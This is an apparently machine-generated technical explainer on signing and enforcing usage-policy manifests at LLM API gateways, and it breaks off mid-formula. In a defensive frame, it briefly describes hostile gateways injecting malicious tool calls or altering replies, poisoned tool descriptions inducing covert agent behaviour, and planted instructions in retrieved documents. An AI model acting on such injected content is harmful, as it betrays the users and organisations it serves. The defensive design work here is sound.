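# Signed usage policies at LLM API gateways and what checking them guarantees

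## What an LLM gateway does and what a signature can show

A large language model (LLM) gateway is a server between an organisation's applications and the companies that host the models. It authenticates the caller of each request, applies the organisation's rules, forwards the request to a model provider and returns the answer. The rules form a usage policy, which specifies who may call which model, with what tools and data, within what limits and for what purposes. An organisation can write this policy in a machine-readable file with a version and a period of validity, then sign it with a cryptographic key. The signed file is a policy manifest, and the gateway can verify its signature before relying on the rules.

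A reader can draw only a fairly narrow conclusion from a valid signature on such a file, and only under certain assumptions. The limits are easier to see once we know what happens to a request on its way to a model and who controls each step.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes the gateway at the payments company PayPal. As of September 2026, it served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day across more than 100 models. According to the paper, connecting every team directly to every vendor instead scatters long-lived keys across applications, ties each application to one vendor's format, and leaves security and finance staff with no single place to watch or control the traffic.

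### One call, there and back

Suppose a customer-support application needs a summary of a complaint. It writes a chat-completion request, which is a structured text document that names a model, contains the conversation so far and may declare tools that the application can run when the model calls them. The application sends this document and a credential to the gateway over a connection encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS, the encryption behind "https"). At PayPal this credential is internal, and neither developers nor business applications hold a vendor's key. Developers present a personal access token, and business applications present a credential tied to their registration.

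The encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which has to decrypt the request because the model's name is in the message body and the gateway needs it to route the request. PayPal's control service then authenticates the caller, looks up the model in a registry, checks whether the caller may use it, obtains the vendor's credential, and evaluates rate and spending limits. A caller who asks for a forbidden model gets the same "not found" reply as one who asks for a model that does not exist. If the control service is down, the gateway rejects the request, which engineers call failing closed.

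If a request passes, the gateway translates it into the format the provider expects, attaches the provider's credential, and sends it over a second TLS connection. The provider runs the model and streams the answer back. The gateway translates each piece into the caller's format and counts the tokens, then prices the call and records the spending at the end. In a benchmark against a simulated provider, the core request path added a median of 4 milliseconds.

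Between the two encrypted connections, the gateway holds everything in plain text: the prompt, the tool definitions, the tool outputs, the answer, and any password someone pasted into the conversation. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe this position as a machine-in-the-middle by design. The gateway can apply content rules only because it can read this text. Where a use case requires it, PayPal's gateway searches prompts for personal and payment data, replaces what it finds with realistic stand-ins before the text reaches the provider, and restores the originals in the response.

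The same access lets the operator tamper with requests and replies. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) lists substituting a cheaper model, altering a response and inventing usage figures, all while returning a reply that looks normal. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) adds that a gateway may silently drop part of a long conversation. Some operators are hostile. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement study in which 9 of 428 commodity services injected malicious tool calls. Unless the decrypting code runs in an enclave (a region of the processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it), the application cannot tell from outside whether a reply is the provider's own.

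Who holds the vendor's key also affects enforcement. A leaked application configuration at PayPal exposes no vendor credential, and an application without one cannot use the company's account to bypass the gateway. However, the gateway can obtain credentials for every provider, which is why Sasidharan and colleagues call it a high-value target.

### Author, operator, application, provider

Every proposal to sign a usage policy involves four roles. The author decides on the rules and signs them, the operator runs the gateway, the calling application sends requests, and the provider hosts the model.

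One organisation often fills several of these roles. PayPal's administrators write the policies, PayPal runs the gateway, and PayPal's developers and applications call it. The company is also partly its own provider, since it runs open-weight models inside its private network, though it reaches models such as Gemini and Claude through a Google service. By contrast, a router is a gateway run by a third party, which forwards calls to several providers under its own accounts. The application and the operator then belong to different organisations, and Xie and colleagues treat the operator as the adversary. The rules can also have two authors. The design in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* requires a route to satisfy both the operator's service policy and a contract from the client.

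How useful a signature is depends heavily on whether the policy's author also operates the gateway. If the same people do both on the same machines, a signature mostly protects them from accidents and from intruders who tamper with the policy in storage. A customer who gives a signed policy to someone else's gateway also hopes that the operator will follow rules it did not write.

An organisation's usage policy is also separate from the provider's terms of use and from the model's training. The terms are a contract between the provider and the account holder, who may be the gateway's operator rather than the application's owner. The organisation's signature on a usage policy does not change that contract, so the policy can permit a call that the contract forbids. Training set the model's internal numbers and influences which requests the model declines and how it answers the rest, but it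 does not produce a list of rules that a gateway could load. The support application could therefore send a question that both the usage policy and the provider's terms allow, and the model could still decline to answer it.

The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a policy decision point, which computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, from a policy enforcement point, which enforces those decisions when a request arrives. At PayPal, the decision point is Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that evaluates written rules against the data it receives. The gateway is the enforcement point. It gathers the facts (who is calling, which model, how much they have spent), passes them to Open Policy Agent, gets back a verdict such as "block", and carries it out. Only the enforcement point can stop a request, so a "block"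 verdict has no effect if the gateway ignores it.

### Hashes, shared secrets and key pairs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen digest, or two different inputs that produce the same one. For example, if someone changes a spending cap in a policy file from 100 to 1,000 dollars, the file's digest no longer matches the one recorded earlier. On its own, comparing digests reliably catches only accidental changes, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the recorded digest too.

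A message authentication code closes that gap with a secret key shared by two parties, such as a security team and a gateway. The team computes a short tag from the key and the policy, and the gateway recomputes the tag and accepts the policy only if the two tags match. But because the same key both makes and checks tags, the gateway can also forge a policy, and an auditor who is shown the tag cannot tell whether the team or the gateway made it.

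With digital signatures, the author keeps a private key that produces signatures and hands out a public key that can only check them. For example, a security team can sign one policy for twenty gateways to verify, and none of the gateways can sign a new policy in the team's name. In most of the schemes that NIST approves, the signer hashes the document and signs the resulting digest, and the verifier hashes the received copy before checking the signature.

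Products sometimes use the same name for both techniques. The guide *Chap 6. OPA Bundle* explains that Open Policy Agent accepts either kind for what it calls a signed policy, whether HMAC, a common message authentication code, or the key-pair algorithms RSA and ECDSA. The sample token in Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* documentation can mislead readers because its decoded header names HMAC as the algorithm, while its contents label the key "myPublicKey". A reader who wants to know what a "signed" policy proves should check the algorithm first.

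To know who signed a message, a verifier needs a trustworthy link between the public key and its owner. NIST gives the example of a stranger who generates a valid key pair, signs a message with it and claims the message is from the US President. One way to provide this link is a certificate, in which a trusted authority signs a statement that a given key belongs to a given party. Another is to deliver the key separately. For example, an administrator can add the policy author's public key to the gateway's configuration by hand, so that the gateway never has to take a key from the same package as the policy it is checking.

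Even a genuine message can do harm if it arrives twice. NIST's *replay attack* entry defines a replay attack as capturing a transmission and sending it again to gain an unauthorised effect. The usual remedy is a nonce, which NIST describes as a time-varying value with an acceptably small chance of repeating. An application can put a fresh random number into each signed request, for example, and the gateway refuses any request whose number it has already received. Nonces suit single-use messages, but a policy stays in force for thousands of requests, so protection against stale copies has to come from something else, such as a version number or an expiry date.

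### What a valid signature shows

A verifier uses a public key $pk$ to check a signature $\sigma$ against the exact bytes $m$ of a document. If $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$ succeeds, the verifier may conclude that the holder of the private key matching $pk$ signed $m$.

The conclusion depends on existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, a property that Xie and colleagues also rely on in their design. In this attack, the attacker may ask the key holder to sign any messages $m_1, \dots, m_q$ and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message $m^*$ that is not among them. A scheme has the property if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of winning. Collecting old signed policies therefore does not help such an attacker forge a signature on a new one.

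Checking a signature ties it to a key, but the verifier needs further assurances to tie that key to a person or department. NIST requires three before a verifier treats a signature as valid: that the signatory is who they claim to be, that the public key is mathematically sound, and that the signatory possessed the private key at the time of signing. The private key must also have stayed secret. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer.

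A failed check shows even less, because tampering, a damaged download or the wrong public key could each cause it. According to NIST, one can't infer from the failure whether the data is correct.

A valid signature does not show that a policy's content is correct. If someone means to allow a model for one department but types the name of another before signing, the signature will still verify. Catching such errors requires separate checks. PayPal's control plane, for instance, rejects a set of spending caps unless the monthly cap exceeds the weekly one and the weekly exceeds the daily, and for some changes it requires approval from someone other than the person who proposed them.

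A signature also does not show that a policy is current. A policy signed two years ago verifies as well as one signed this morning, and including a date in the policy does not solve this, because the signer chooses the date. Barker (2009) notes in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* that a stated signing time provides no assurance unless its accuracy can be trusted. NIST (2025) has proposed to withdraw that document, on the grounds that other standards bodies now offer fuller guidance on timestamps. The point still applies to working software such as Open Policy Agent, whose format has a field for the signing time that the verification procedure does not use. The sample token carries a time in June 2020, and none of the listed checks would reject it for its age.

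A signature on a policy file also doesn't show whether the gateway enforces the policy. PayPal tests new spending rules in shadow mode, in which the system evaluates each rule against real traffic and reports the result but blocks nobody. A gateway in this mode can load a policy and compute every decision correctly while still letting every request through, and the signature would look the same as if the policy were enforced.

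The last gap is that a signature doesn't show whether the signer is honest. A thief with a stolen private key can produce signatures that no verifier can distinguish from the owner's. A disgruntled administrator who already has access to the key can do the same without stealing it. NIST also warns that if a trusted party generates the key pair for the owner, that party knows the private key and must be trusted not to pose as the owner.

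### The same policy with and without a signature

An ordinary configuration file has none of these safeguards. PayPal's gateway receives its rules as versioned bundles from a central store, and a log records every change, but Sasidharan and colleagues do not mention signing the bundles. Without signatures, a gateway has to trust the server that distributes the rules. An encrypted connection can confirm that the gateway has reached the right server, but it cannot show whether an intruder has edited the files there.

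Open Policy Agent can load policy bundles with or without signing. Without signing, the agent downloads a bundle and activates it. With signing, the bundle also contains a signed list of every other file and its digest. The agent checks the list's signature against a public key from its own configuration. It then checks that the bundle contains exactly the listed files, so nobody can add or remove one, and hashes each file to compare its digest with the one listed. If any check fails, the agent reports an error and keeps using the policy it already has.

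If the agent is configured to require signatures, an intruder on the bundle server can withhold updates or offer old bundles, but cannot write new rules. Without that setting, the agent activates unsigned bundles as before. Anyone who can edit the configuration can therefore remove the requirement or substitute another key. Signing moves trust from the server and the network to the key's holder, the gateway's configuration and the gateway's software, and the operator controls the last two. A customer or auditor with a copy of the signed bundle and the right public key can repeat all the checks themselves and confirm who signed which rules, but the checks don't show whether the gateway applied those rules to any call.

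## The policy manifest and the rules it can express

A signature covers every line of a policy file, including lines that no gateway could enforce. Whether a gateway can enforce a line depends on what information that requires. The example in this section is an insurer whose claims staff use an assistant that reads claim files through one tool, `lookup_claim`, and asks a model to summarise them or draft letters. The insurer's security team writes the policy, and the insurer runs the gateway itself.

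Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, observes that organisations lack a standard way to write a deployed system's conditions of use in machine-readable form, so the layout below is only one of many possible. Version 7 of the insurer's manifest could read:

```json
{
  "policy_id": "claims-assistant",
  "version": 7,
  "issuer": "Example Insurance security team",
  "key_id": "policy-2026",
  "valid_from": "2026-10-01T00:00:00Z",
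  "valid_to": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z",
  "subjects": ["claims-assistant"],
  "models": ["model-a", "model-b"],
  "tools": ["lookup_claim"],
  "region": "EU",
  "max_output_tokens": 2000,
  "daily_tokens": 500000,
  "guardrails": ["mask_bank_details"],
  "purpose": "claims handling",
  "default": "deny",
  "signature": "(added after signing)"
}
```

The `issuer` field names the author, and `key_id` identifies which public key in the gateway's own configuration to use. The version number rises with each edition so the gateway can tell a newer policy from an older one. The two dates set the freshness window, the period when the gateway accepts the policy. The `subjects` field lists the callers the rules apply to. The gateway compares this list with the identity it established when it authenticated the request.

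The next fields set limits. The assistant may use two models and one tool, the provider must process the data in the EU, and no answer may exceed 2,000 tokens. The assistant's daily budget is 500,000 tokens across all calls. The `guardrails` field lists filters that must run on every call, here one that masks bank details. The `purpose` field, which is the hardest in the file to enforce, records what the calls are for.

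The default decision applies to anything the other lines don't cover. If the assistant declares a second tool, `send_email`, no line allows it, so the gateway refuses the request. The format also has to define what a missing field means. If the author forgets the `region` line, one gateway may treat its absence as "any region" and another as "no region", and both would find the signature valid.

### From a file to signed bytes

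Suppose a colleague tidies the manifest by adding spaces and moving `version` to the end. The rules are the same, but the bytes differ, so the digest changes and the signature fails. A canonical encoding avoids this by giving equal content one fixed byte form. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define one for JSON, the text format used above, and call it the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). The encoder removes the spaces between elements, writes numbers and strings in one fixed way, sorts the field names at every level of nesting, and converts the result to bytes in the UTF-8 character encoding. Without its signature field, the manifest becomes a single line, broken up here for display:

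```
{"daily_tokens":500000,"default":"deny","guardrails":["mask_bank_details"],
"issuer":"Example Insurance security team","key_id":"policy-2026",
"max_output_tokens":2000,"models":["model-a","model-b"],
"policy_id":"claims-assistant","purpose":"claims handling","region":"EU",
"subjects":["claims-assistant"],"tools":["lookup_claim"],
"valid_from":"2026-10-01T00:00:00Z","valid_to":"2026-12-31T23:59:59Z","version":7}
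```

If $M$ is the manifest without its signature field and $sk$ is the security team's private key, the team computes

$$m = \mathrm{JCS}(M), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m).$$

If the scheme hashes $m$ with SHA-256, the digest is 32 bytes long. The team then puts $\sigma$ in the signature field. A gateway removes that field, repeats the encoding and verifies $\sigma$ against the $m$ it has rebuilt. Rundgren and colleagues require a receiver to check, in order, that the JSON is well formed, that the content follows the conventions for that type of document, and that the signature is valid, and to abort if any check fails.

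JCS encoding removes only some of the differences that a reader would consider meaningless. It writes `2000`, `2000.0` and `2e3` all as `2000`, but it keeps lists in their original order, so swapping the two models changes the digest even if the gateway treats both orders alike. It also leaves accented letters unchanged, so the two ways of writing "é" in Unicode produce different digests. Very large whole numbers can lose digits in the number format that JCS assumes, so the specification recommends writing them as strings. The specification also forbids repeating a field name, since two programs could otherwise read different token limits from the same file.

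The JSON Web Signature format solves the same problem by encoding the document as an unreadable string and signing that. With JCS, the signed policy remains ordinary JSON that staff can read in logs and compare between versions. RFC 8785, which defines JCS, is informational, not an Internet standard, so the policy's author and the gateway have to agree to use it.

### Documents that resemble a policy manifest

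Several other documents look much like a policy manifest but cover different things for different lengths of time.

| Document | What it ties together | How long it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy manifest | An author's key and the rules for many requests | Until it expires or a new version replaces it |
| Request manifest | A caller's key and the content of one call | That call only |
| Capability token | A permission and a narrow set of actions | A period the issuer sets, usually short |
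| Signed tool description | A publisher's key and the text describing a tool | Until the publisher revises the tool |
| Policy Card | A deployed system and its rules and audit duties, without a signature | One version, with optional dates |

The policy manifest sets out what the insurer allows. To record what it is asking for, the claims assistant might sign a request manifest containing the model's name, a digest of the prompt and a nonce.

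Unlike a copy of the policy manifest, a capability token gives permission to whoever legitimately presents it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a hub that can issue such a token for a single narrow action once an AI agent has met the conditions. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on AI agent security, recommends limiting the scope and lifetime of such permissions and requiring fresh authorisation when the context changes.

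A model uses a tool's description to learn what the tool does and which arguments to supply. Chen and colleagues report that poisoned descriptions can induce unsafe or covert behaviour. If the publisher signs the description, a gateway can detect changes made by anyone else, but the tool can still do things its description omits. The insurer's manifest permits `lookup_claim` by name only, so someone could change the description behind that name without invalidating the policy's signature. A careful author would therefore add a digest of the approved description to the manifest. Few systems seem to offer this protection. Of the 12 defence systems that Chen and colleagues compare, only one addresses tool provenance, and none of the 10 benchmarks they examine tests whether an agent exceeds its declared permissions.

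The policy manifest most closely resembles Mavračić's Policy Card, a JSON document with ten sections. Each of the card's action rules allows an action, denies it or requires escalation. The card also includes information that a gateway would not need when deciding a request, such as how long to keep logs and which clauses of the EU AI Act a control supports. Every exception needs an approver, a justification and a time limit. An accompanying validator rejects a card if its end date precedes its start date or its logs would expire before the next review. Mavračić mentions cryptographic attestation only as a possible extension, so a card can list its owner, but a gateway cannot confirm who wrote it.

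### Signed bundles in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent, the engine that computes decisions at PayPal, uses rules written as small programs in a language called Rego. The data they consult sits in separate files, and a compressed archive called a bundle can contain both. The insurer could include its manifest as a data file, next to a Rego rule that compares each request with it. The figure 2,000 has no effect until a rule reads it. If the team signed only the manifest, anyone who could edit the rule could cancel the limit without touching the manifest, whereas a signature on the whole bundle covers both files.

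The agent currently accepts only one signature per bundle, so an insurer cannot use this format to require that both its security team and its lawyers sign. The agent sorts the fields in data files before hashing them, much as JCS does, so reformatting does not change the digest. It hashes Rego files byte for byte, so even a new comment changes the digest. The author chooses the hash function, and the options still include MD5 and SHA-1, for which attackers can construct two different files with the same digest.

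The signed part can also contain a scope, a label that must exactly match the agent's configuration. With separate labels for testing and production, the insurer could prevent a test policy from loading on the live gateway. But the agent does not check a bundle's age, and the revision label is a string, often a code-repository identifier, that does not show which of two bundles is newer. To make a policy expire, its author has to write a Rego rule that compares the date in the manifest with the current time.

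For frequent changes, Open Policy Agent offers delta bundles, which send only the altered data, but it does not support signing them. They would suit a budget that changes every hour, but the insurer's signed policy would then contain an unsigned number. An empty list of changes in a delta bundle also deletes all the data in the agent's memory. The assistant then stops working if the insurer's rule allows only listed models, whereas a rule that blocks only listed models would allow every model.

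### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A gateway cannot enforce some rules, however carefully they are written. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses mechanisms that monitor a system step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a mechanism can base its decision only on the steps so far and the one about to happen, not on what the system will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

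Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property, which means that every violation occurs at some definite point and nothing afterwards can undo it. Let $e$ be a sequence of steps, $e[..i]$ its first $i$ steps, and $G$ the set of permitted sequences. Then $G$ is a safety property if

$$e \notin G \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall t:\; e[..i]\,t \notin G.$$

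In words, every forbidden sequence has a finite beginning that stays forbidden whatever steps $t$ follow. The insurer's daily budget is a rule of this kind, because once the assistant has used 500,001 tokens in a day, no later call can bring the total back within the limit.

The rule "every claim eventually receives a reply" does not have this form. A reply could still arrive however long a claim has waited, so the monitor can never detect a violation. A ban on revealing whether a claimant has a fraud flag also lacks this form. Whether a bland letter reveals the flag depends on what the assistant would have written if the flag had been different, but the gateway can check only the letter that was actually written. The gateway can enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every request that contains the flag, but this also blocks harmless uses.

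There are even safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. For example, it cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than 30 seconds for access, because it cannot stop time from passing.

Schneider describes the policies that a monitor can enforce with security automata, each a set of states and the steps permitted in each state. One of his examples forbids sending a message after reading a file. Suppose a later version of the insurer's policy adds the `send_email` tool. The gateway would start in the state "no claim read" and move to "claim read" when it passes on a call to `lookup_claim`. In the second state, it would block any call to `send_email`. Basin et al. (2012) also count history-based access rules as enforceable. Several automata running together enforce all their policies at once, so a gateway can check each line of a manifest separately and refuse the request if any check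 fails.

This all assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step, can stop it, and cannot be tampered with by the program it watches. The first condition is called complete mediation. Schneider also warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule covers only those its author identified. Gateways are particularly exposed to this problem because the claims assistant runs its own tools, and only the assistant's traffic with the model passes through the gateway. The gateway can withhold the model's request to call `send_email`, but it cannot stop the assistant's own code from sending an email.

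### What the gateway needs to know

Enforceable rules still differ in how much information they require. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write each rule $j$ as a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0,1].$$

Here $A$ is the agent's identity and registered details, $P_i$ is the path of steps it has taken so far, $s^*$ is the step it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is a shared record covering all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the step would break the rule, which is 0 or 1 for most practical rules. It has to be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs gets the same answer. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but it is useful to sort the lines of a manifest by which of these inputs each rule needs.

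To check the rules on permitted models and tools, the gateway needs only the caller's identity and the request. It compares the model and tool names in the request with its lists, and it can enforce the 2,000-token limit by lowering the maximum set in the request. A signature is most useful for rules like these because anyone with the manifest and an authentic copy of the request can recompute the decision.

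The daily budget also depends on state kept outside the manifest. The signed manifest contains the limit, but the running total is stored in a database that the signature does not cover. If someone resets the counter at noon, the assistant could use nearly twice its allowance under a valid policy. The gateway also can't determine in advance how long an answer will be. With 499,000 tokens already used, a 500-token request fits the budget if the answer is short but exceeds it if the answer runs to 2,000 tokens.

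Other rules depend on the order of earlier calls. Kaptein and colleagues point out that reading a database is harmless by itself, but reading it and then sending an external email could leak data. Their examples include requiring a check for personal data before any step that uses such data, and human approval before a high-risk agent acts externally. The gateway rarely needs the full history to enforce these rules. It can keep a few values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far and whether someone has given approval. But it needs a reliable way to tell which calls belong to the same task. A chat request contains the earlier conversation, but the application writes that text and could leave parts out, so the gateway should keep its own record.

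Sometimes a rule depends on another agent's history. An insurer might forbid its pricing assistant from receiving anything derived from medical files that the claims assistant has read. Each assistant could stay within its own permissions while the two together broke the rule, and the violation would be visible only in the shared record $\Sigma$.

When each rule $j$ returns a probability $\pi_j$ that it was broken, Kaptein and colleagues combine the probabilities into one score, $v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$. Two rules with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 give a score of 0.6. This score equals the chance that at least one rule was broken only if the violations are independent, which is doubtful when the same email triggers both rules. The insurer would also have to choose the score at which the gateway blocks a call. That threshold belongs in the signed manifest because it is part of the policy.

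Compliance with the `region` line depends partly on a fact outside the gateway. The gateway can send the request to an address that the provider describes as European, but it cannot check where the provider processes the data. Similarly, compliance with a rule that staff may ask only about open claims depends on the claims database.

Enforcing a rule such as "give no legal advice" requires judging what a text means. Gateways usually leave this judgment to a guardrail, which is often a model and can be wrong. Kaptein and colleagues treat such a model's verdict as another step in the path, which a deterministic rule can then require. The `guardrails` line in the insurer's manifest works the same way. The gateway can strictly enforce that the filter runs, but it cannot ensure that the filter finds every bank detail.

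### "Only for claims handling"

The simplest way to enforce the `purpose` line is to have the assistant attach a purpose label to each request, which the gateway compares with the manifest. The gateway can make this comparison without error, but it shows only what the caller declared. An employee's request for help writing a job application will pass, because the software attaches "claims handling" to everything it sends. Kaptein and colleagues' example of a purpose rule checks even less. It rejects an agent registered without a stated purpose, but does not compare the purpose with anything the agent does.

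A guardrail could catch the job application because its text has nothing to do with insurance claims. It couldn't catch a handler who requests a summary of a claimant's injuries to pass to the sales department, because a handler who needs the summary to decide a payment would send the same request and receive the same answer. The two handlers differ only in what they do afterwards, which the gateway doesn't observe. A deterministic rule returns the same verdict for the same messages, so it can't allow one handler and block the other.

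The insurer can still make misuse harder by issuing credentials only to the claims department, permitting only the `lookup_claim` tool and requiring a claim number in each request. The gateway can enforce all three, but a request that meets them may serve another purpose.

Salfeld-Nebgen suggests using evidence from independent sources. An agent declares the action it wants to take, and a governance hub replies with a random identifier and a list of facts that others must confirm. The agent then collects signed statements from those sources. Each statement contains the identifier, the source's name, an expiry time and the facts. The hub checks the signatures against keys it already has, and checks that the identifiers match and that no statement is missing or expired. It then applies a fixed policy that denies by default. In the paper's software example, an agent may release new code only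 if separate services confirm that the tests passed, at least two people approved the change and a scan found no serious vulnerabilities.

The insurer's claims database could attest that a claim is open, and a staffing system could attest that the employee is assigned to it. The gateway could then refuse requests about closed claims or claims assigned to other employees, which would prevent staff from browsing claim files out of curiosity.

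Collecting several statements for every action adds delay, and Salfeld-Nebgen considers the approach poorly suited to routine, high-volume work. The insurer could collect them once, when a handler opens a claim, but later calls would rest on older evidence. The hub can confirm only that a source signed a fact, so it would accept a signed statement that repeats an error in the claims database. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that the model cannot verify the goal behind a request, and compares this to a doctor who follows every procedure while prescribing a drug for an illegitimate purpose. A handler assigned to an open claim could obtain every required statement and still send the summary to the sales department.

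## Checking a request against the signed policy

When the claims assistant calls a model, the gateway has to match the caller, a signed policy and the exact bytes it is about to send to the provider. The order of the steps matters because many failures come from applying a correct check to the wrong input, such as verifying last month's policy or approving text that a later component rewrites.

### The procedure in order

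Suppose the assistant signs each request with its own private key and includes a nonce and the time of signing. The gateway refuses the request if any step below fails or if it can't complete a step.

1. Authenticate the caller. The gateway checks the assistant's credential and looks up the public key on file for it. Without this step, anyone who could reach the gateway could spend the insurer's budget.
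2. Select the policy that belongs to the authenticated identity. If requests could name their own policy, a caller could pick the most lenient one.
3. Verify the policy's signature, version and dates. The version must be at least as high as the highest the gateway has accepted so far, which stops an intruder from bringing back older rules. A gateway that applied the rules before verifying them would be acting on text of unknown origin.
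4. Parse the request once, put it in canonical form and verify the assistant's signature. The gateway also rejects repeated field names here, so that it can't check one `model` field while the provider runs another.
5. Check the time and the nonce. The gateway refuses a request from outside the freshness window or with a nonce it has already stored, and stores any new nonce. Lookup and storage have to be a single operation, or two copies arriving together could both pass. This step follows the signature check because an attacker could otherwise fill the store with nonces from forged requests.
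6. Prepare the outgoing request and evaluate every rule on it. The gateway masks bank details, translates the request into the provider's format and compares the result with the manifest. No rule would catch a change made after this comparison.
7. Reserve budget for the longest possible answer. This comes after the rules so that refused requests cannot tie up the allowance.
8. Forward exactly the bytes that passed. If the gateway rebuilt the request from the original, it could send a model name or tool that it never checked.
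9. Check the response. If the model asks for a tool that is not on the list, the gateway withholds that tool call. When the answer arrives as a stream, the gateway has to hold each tool call until it is complete, and it cannot take back text it has already passed on.
10. Write the record and settle the budget. The gateway should open the record before step 8 and complete it here, so that a crash in mid-call still leaves a trace.

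The reservation in step 7 matters when requests run in parallel. Suppose the assistant has used 495,000 of its 500,000 daily tokens and sends 20 requests at once, each of which could use 2,500. A gateway that checks the total first and updates it later reads 495,000 every time and lets all 20 through, for a possible total of 545,000. With reservations, it admits two and refuses the rest.

Because of step 6, the bytes that reach the provider usually differ from the bytes the assistant signed. The gateway can verify the assistant's signature, but the provider can't and has to rely on the gateway's credential.

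The gateway has to repeat most of this work for every request. It can verify the policy's signature just once, when it loads the policy, and keep the parsed rules in memory, because the result won't change unless the policy's bytes do. It still has to compare the policy's dates with the clock on each request, since the policy may have expired after loading. It can also keep callers' public keys for a short time, at the risk of accepting a key that the insurer has just revoked. It must check the request's signature, the nonce, the budget and any rule that depends on earlier calls every time. Caching those results would save little time anyway. In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) measured about 89 microseconds to verify one signature on an ordinary eight-core machine.

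### Three requests

At 09:00 on 7 October 2026, a handler asks for a summary of a claim. The assistant sends 3,000 tokens of text to `model-a`, declares the tool `lookup_claim` and limits the answer to 1,500 tokens. Version 7 of the manifest is in force, the nonce is new, and the assistant has used 120,000 tokens that day, so every check passes. The gateway reserves 4,500 tokens and forwards the request. The answer takes 400 tokens, so the gateway counts 3,400 as used and releases the other 1,100.

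A contractor then finds the complete request, credential included, in a debugging log and sends it again 20 seconds later. The copy passes the first four steps because it is identical to the original. In step 5, the gateway finds the nonce in its store and refuses the request. Without that store, the gateway would have charged the budget twice and returned the claim summary to the contractor. If the freshness window is 60 seconds, a copy sent an hour later fails on its timestamp alone.

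The third request also declares `send_email`. If someone added the tool after the assistant signed, the signature check fails in step 4. If a faulty update made the assistant add the tool, the signature is valid, but it shows only that the assistant requested the tool. The request then reaches step 6, where the manifest's default of "deny" applies.

The gateway has to remember each nonce only for as long as it would accept the message containing it. With a freshness window $W$, clocks that may differ by $\delta$, and $r$ requests per second, the store holds at most

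$$r\,(W + 2\delta)$$

nonces. At 100 requests per second, a 60-second window and a 5-second clock difference, that is 7,000 entries. A 24-hour window would require about 8.6 million.

If the insurer runs several gateways, they need to share a store, or one gateway could accept a copy that another refuses. A gateway that restarts with an empty store should refuse everything signed before the restart, allowing for the clock difference.

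### Tying a request to one policy

So far, the assistant's signature covers the request but not the policy. If the insurer publishes version 8 while a request is in transit, nothing in the request shows which version the assistant expected. To identify that version, the assistant can compute the digest of the policy $P$ in its canonical form, $d_P = H(\mathrm{JCS}(P))$, and include it in the text it signs.

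HTTP Message Signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised as RFC 9421 in 2024, offers a common format. The signer chooses parts of the message, lists them in a short text and signs that text. For the claims assistant it could read:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": llm-gateway
"content-digest": sha-256=:Xk9...:
"policy-digest": sha-256=:b71...:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "content-digest"
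  "policy-digest");created=1791363600;expires=1791363660;
  nonce="q8Zt...";keyid="claims-assistant-1"
```

The `policy-digest` field is not part of the standard, so the insurer would have to define it. The signature covers the body only through `content-digest`, so the gateway has to hash the body it received and compare the result with that field. Otherwise an attacker could swap the body and leave the field unchanged. The standard also lets each application decide which parts a signature must cover, so a gateway that accepts any valid signature would accept one that doesn't cover the body.

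The gateway should compare the policy digest in the request with the digest of the policy now in force, and refuse the request if they differ. It should not use the request's digest to look up a policy, because a caller could then choose an old, lenient version whose signature is still valid. Even when the digests match, the assistant's signature shows only which rules the assistant specified for the gateway to apply.

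Sender-constrained tokens protect the credential instead. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. A sender-constrained token is tied to a public key, and the caller has to prove that it holds the matching private key. DPoP (RFC 9449), a widely used version, has the caller send a small signed proof with each request, containing the method, the address, the time and a unique identifier. A thief with only the token can't produce that proof. But the proof doesn't cover the message body, so it would not reveal an added tool. It also isn't tied to any policy unless the token's issuer writes the policy's digest into the token.

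Both methods apply only at the gateway, but the claims assistant runs its tools elsewhere. *Cryptographically Binding Authorization Context to LLM and API Request Execution* (Niranjan M M, 2026) proposes that after approving a request, the gateway sign a short-lived statement of what that request may do, including the tools it may use, its level of data access and its resource limits. The statement travels with the request, and each later component verifies it before doing anything with side effects. The server behind `lookup_claim` could then refuse any call without such a statement.

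M M argues that this check blocks unauthorised actions even if a retrieved document contains malicious instructions that no gateway saw. That is true for actions outside the signed scope, if every component does the check. If the statement permits `lookup_claim` without naming a claim, a malicious instruction could still make the assistant open somebody else's file.

### A service that signs whatever passes the rules

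In some designs the signature on a request comes from a checking service and not from the caller. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution*, developed one at Polytechnique Montréal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Their system turns each tool call that a model proposes into a request manifest

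$$M = (M_u, M_m, \tau), \qquad M_u \cap M_m = \emptyset.$$

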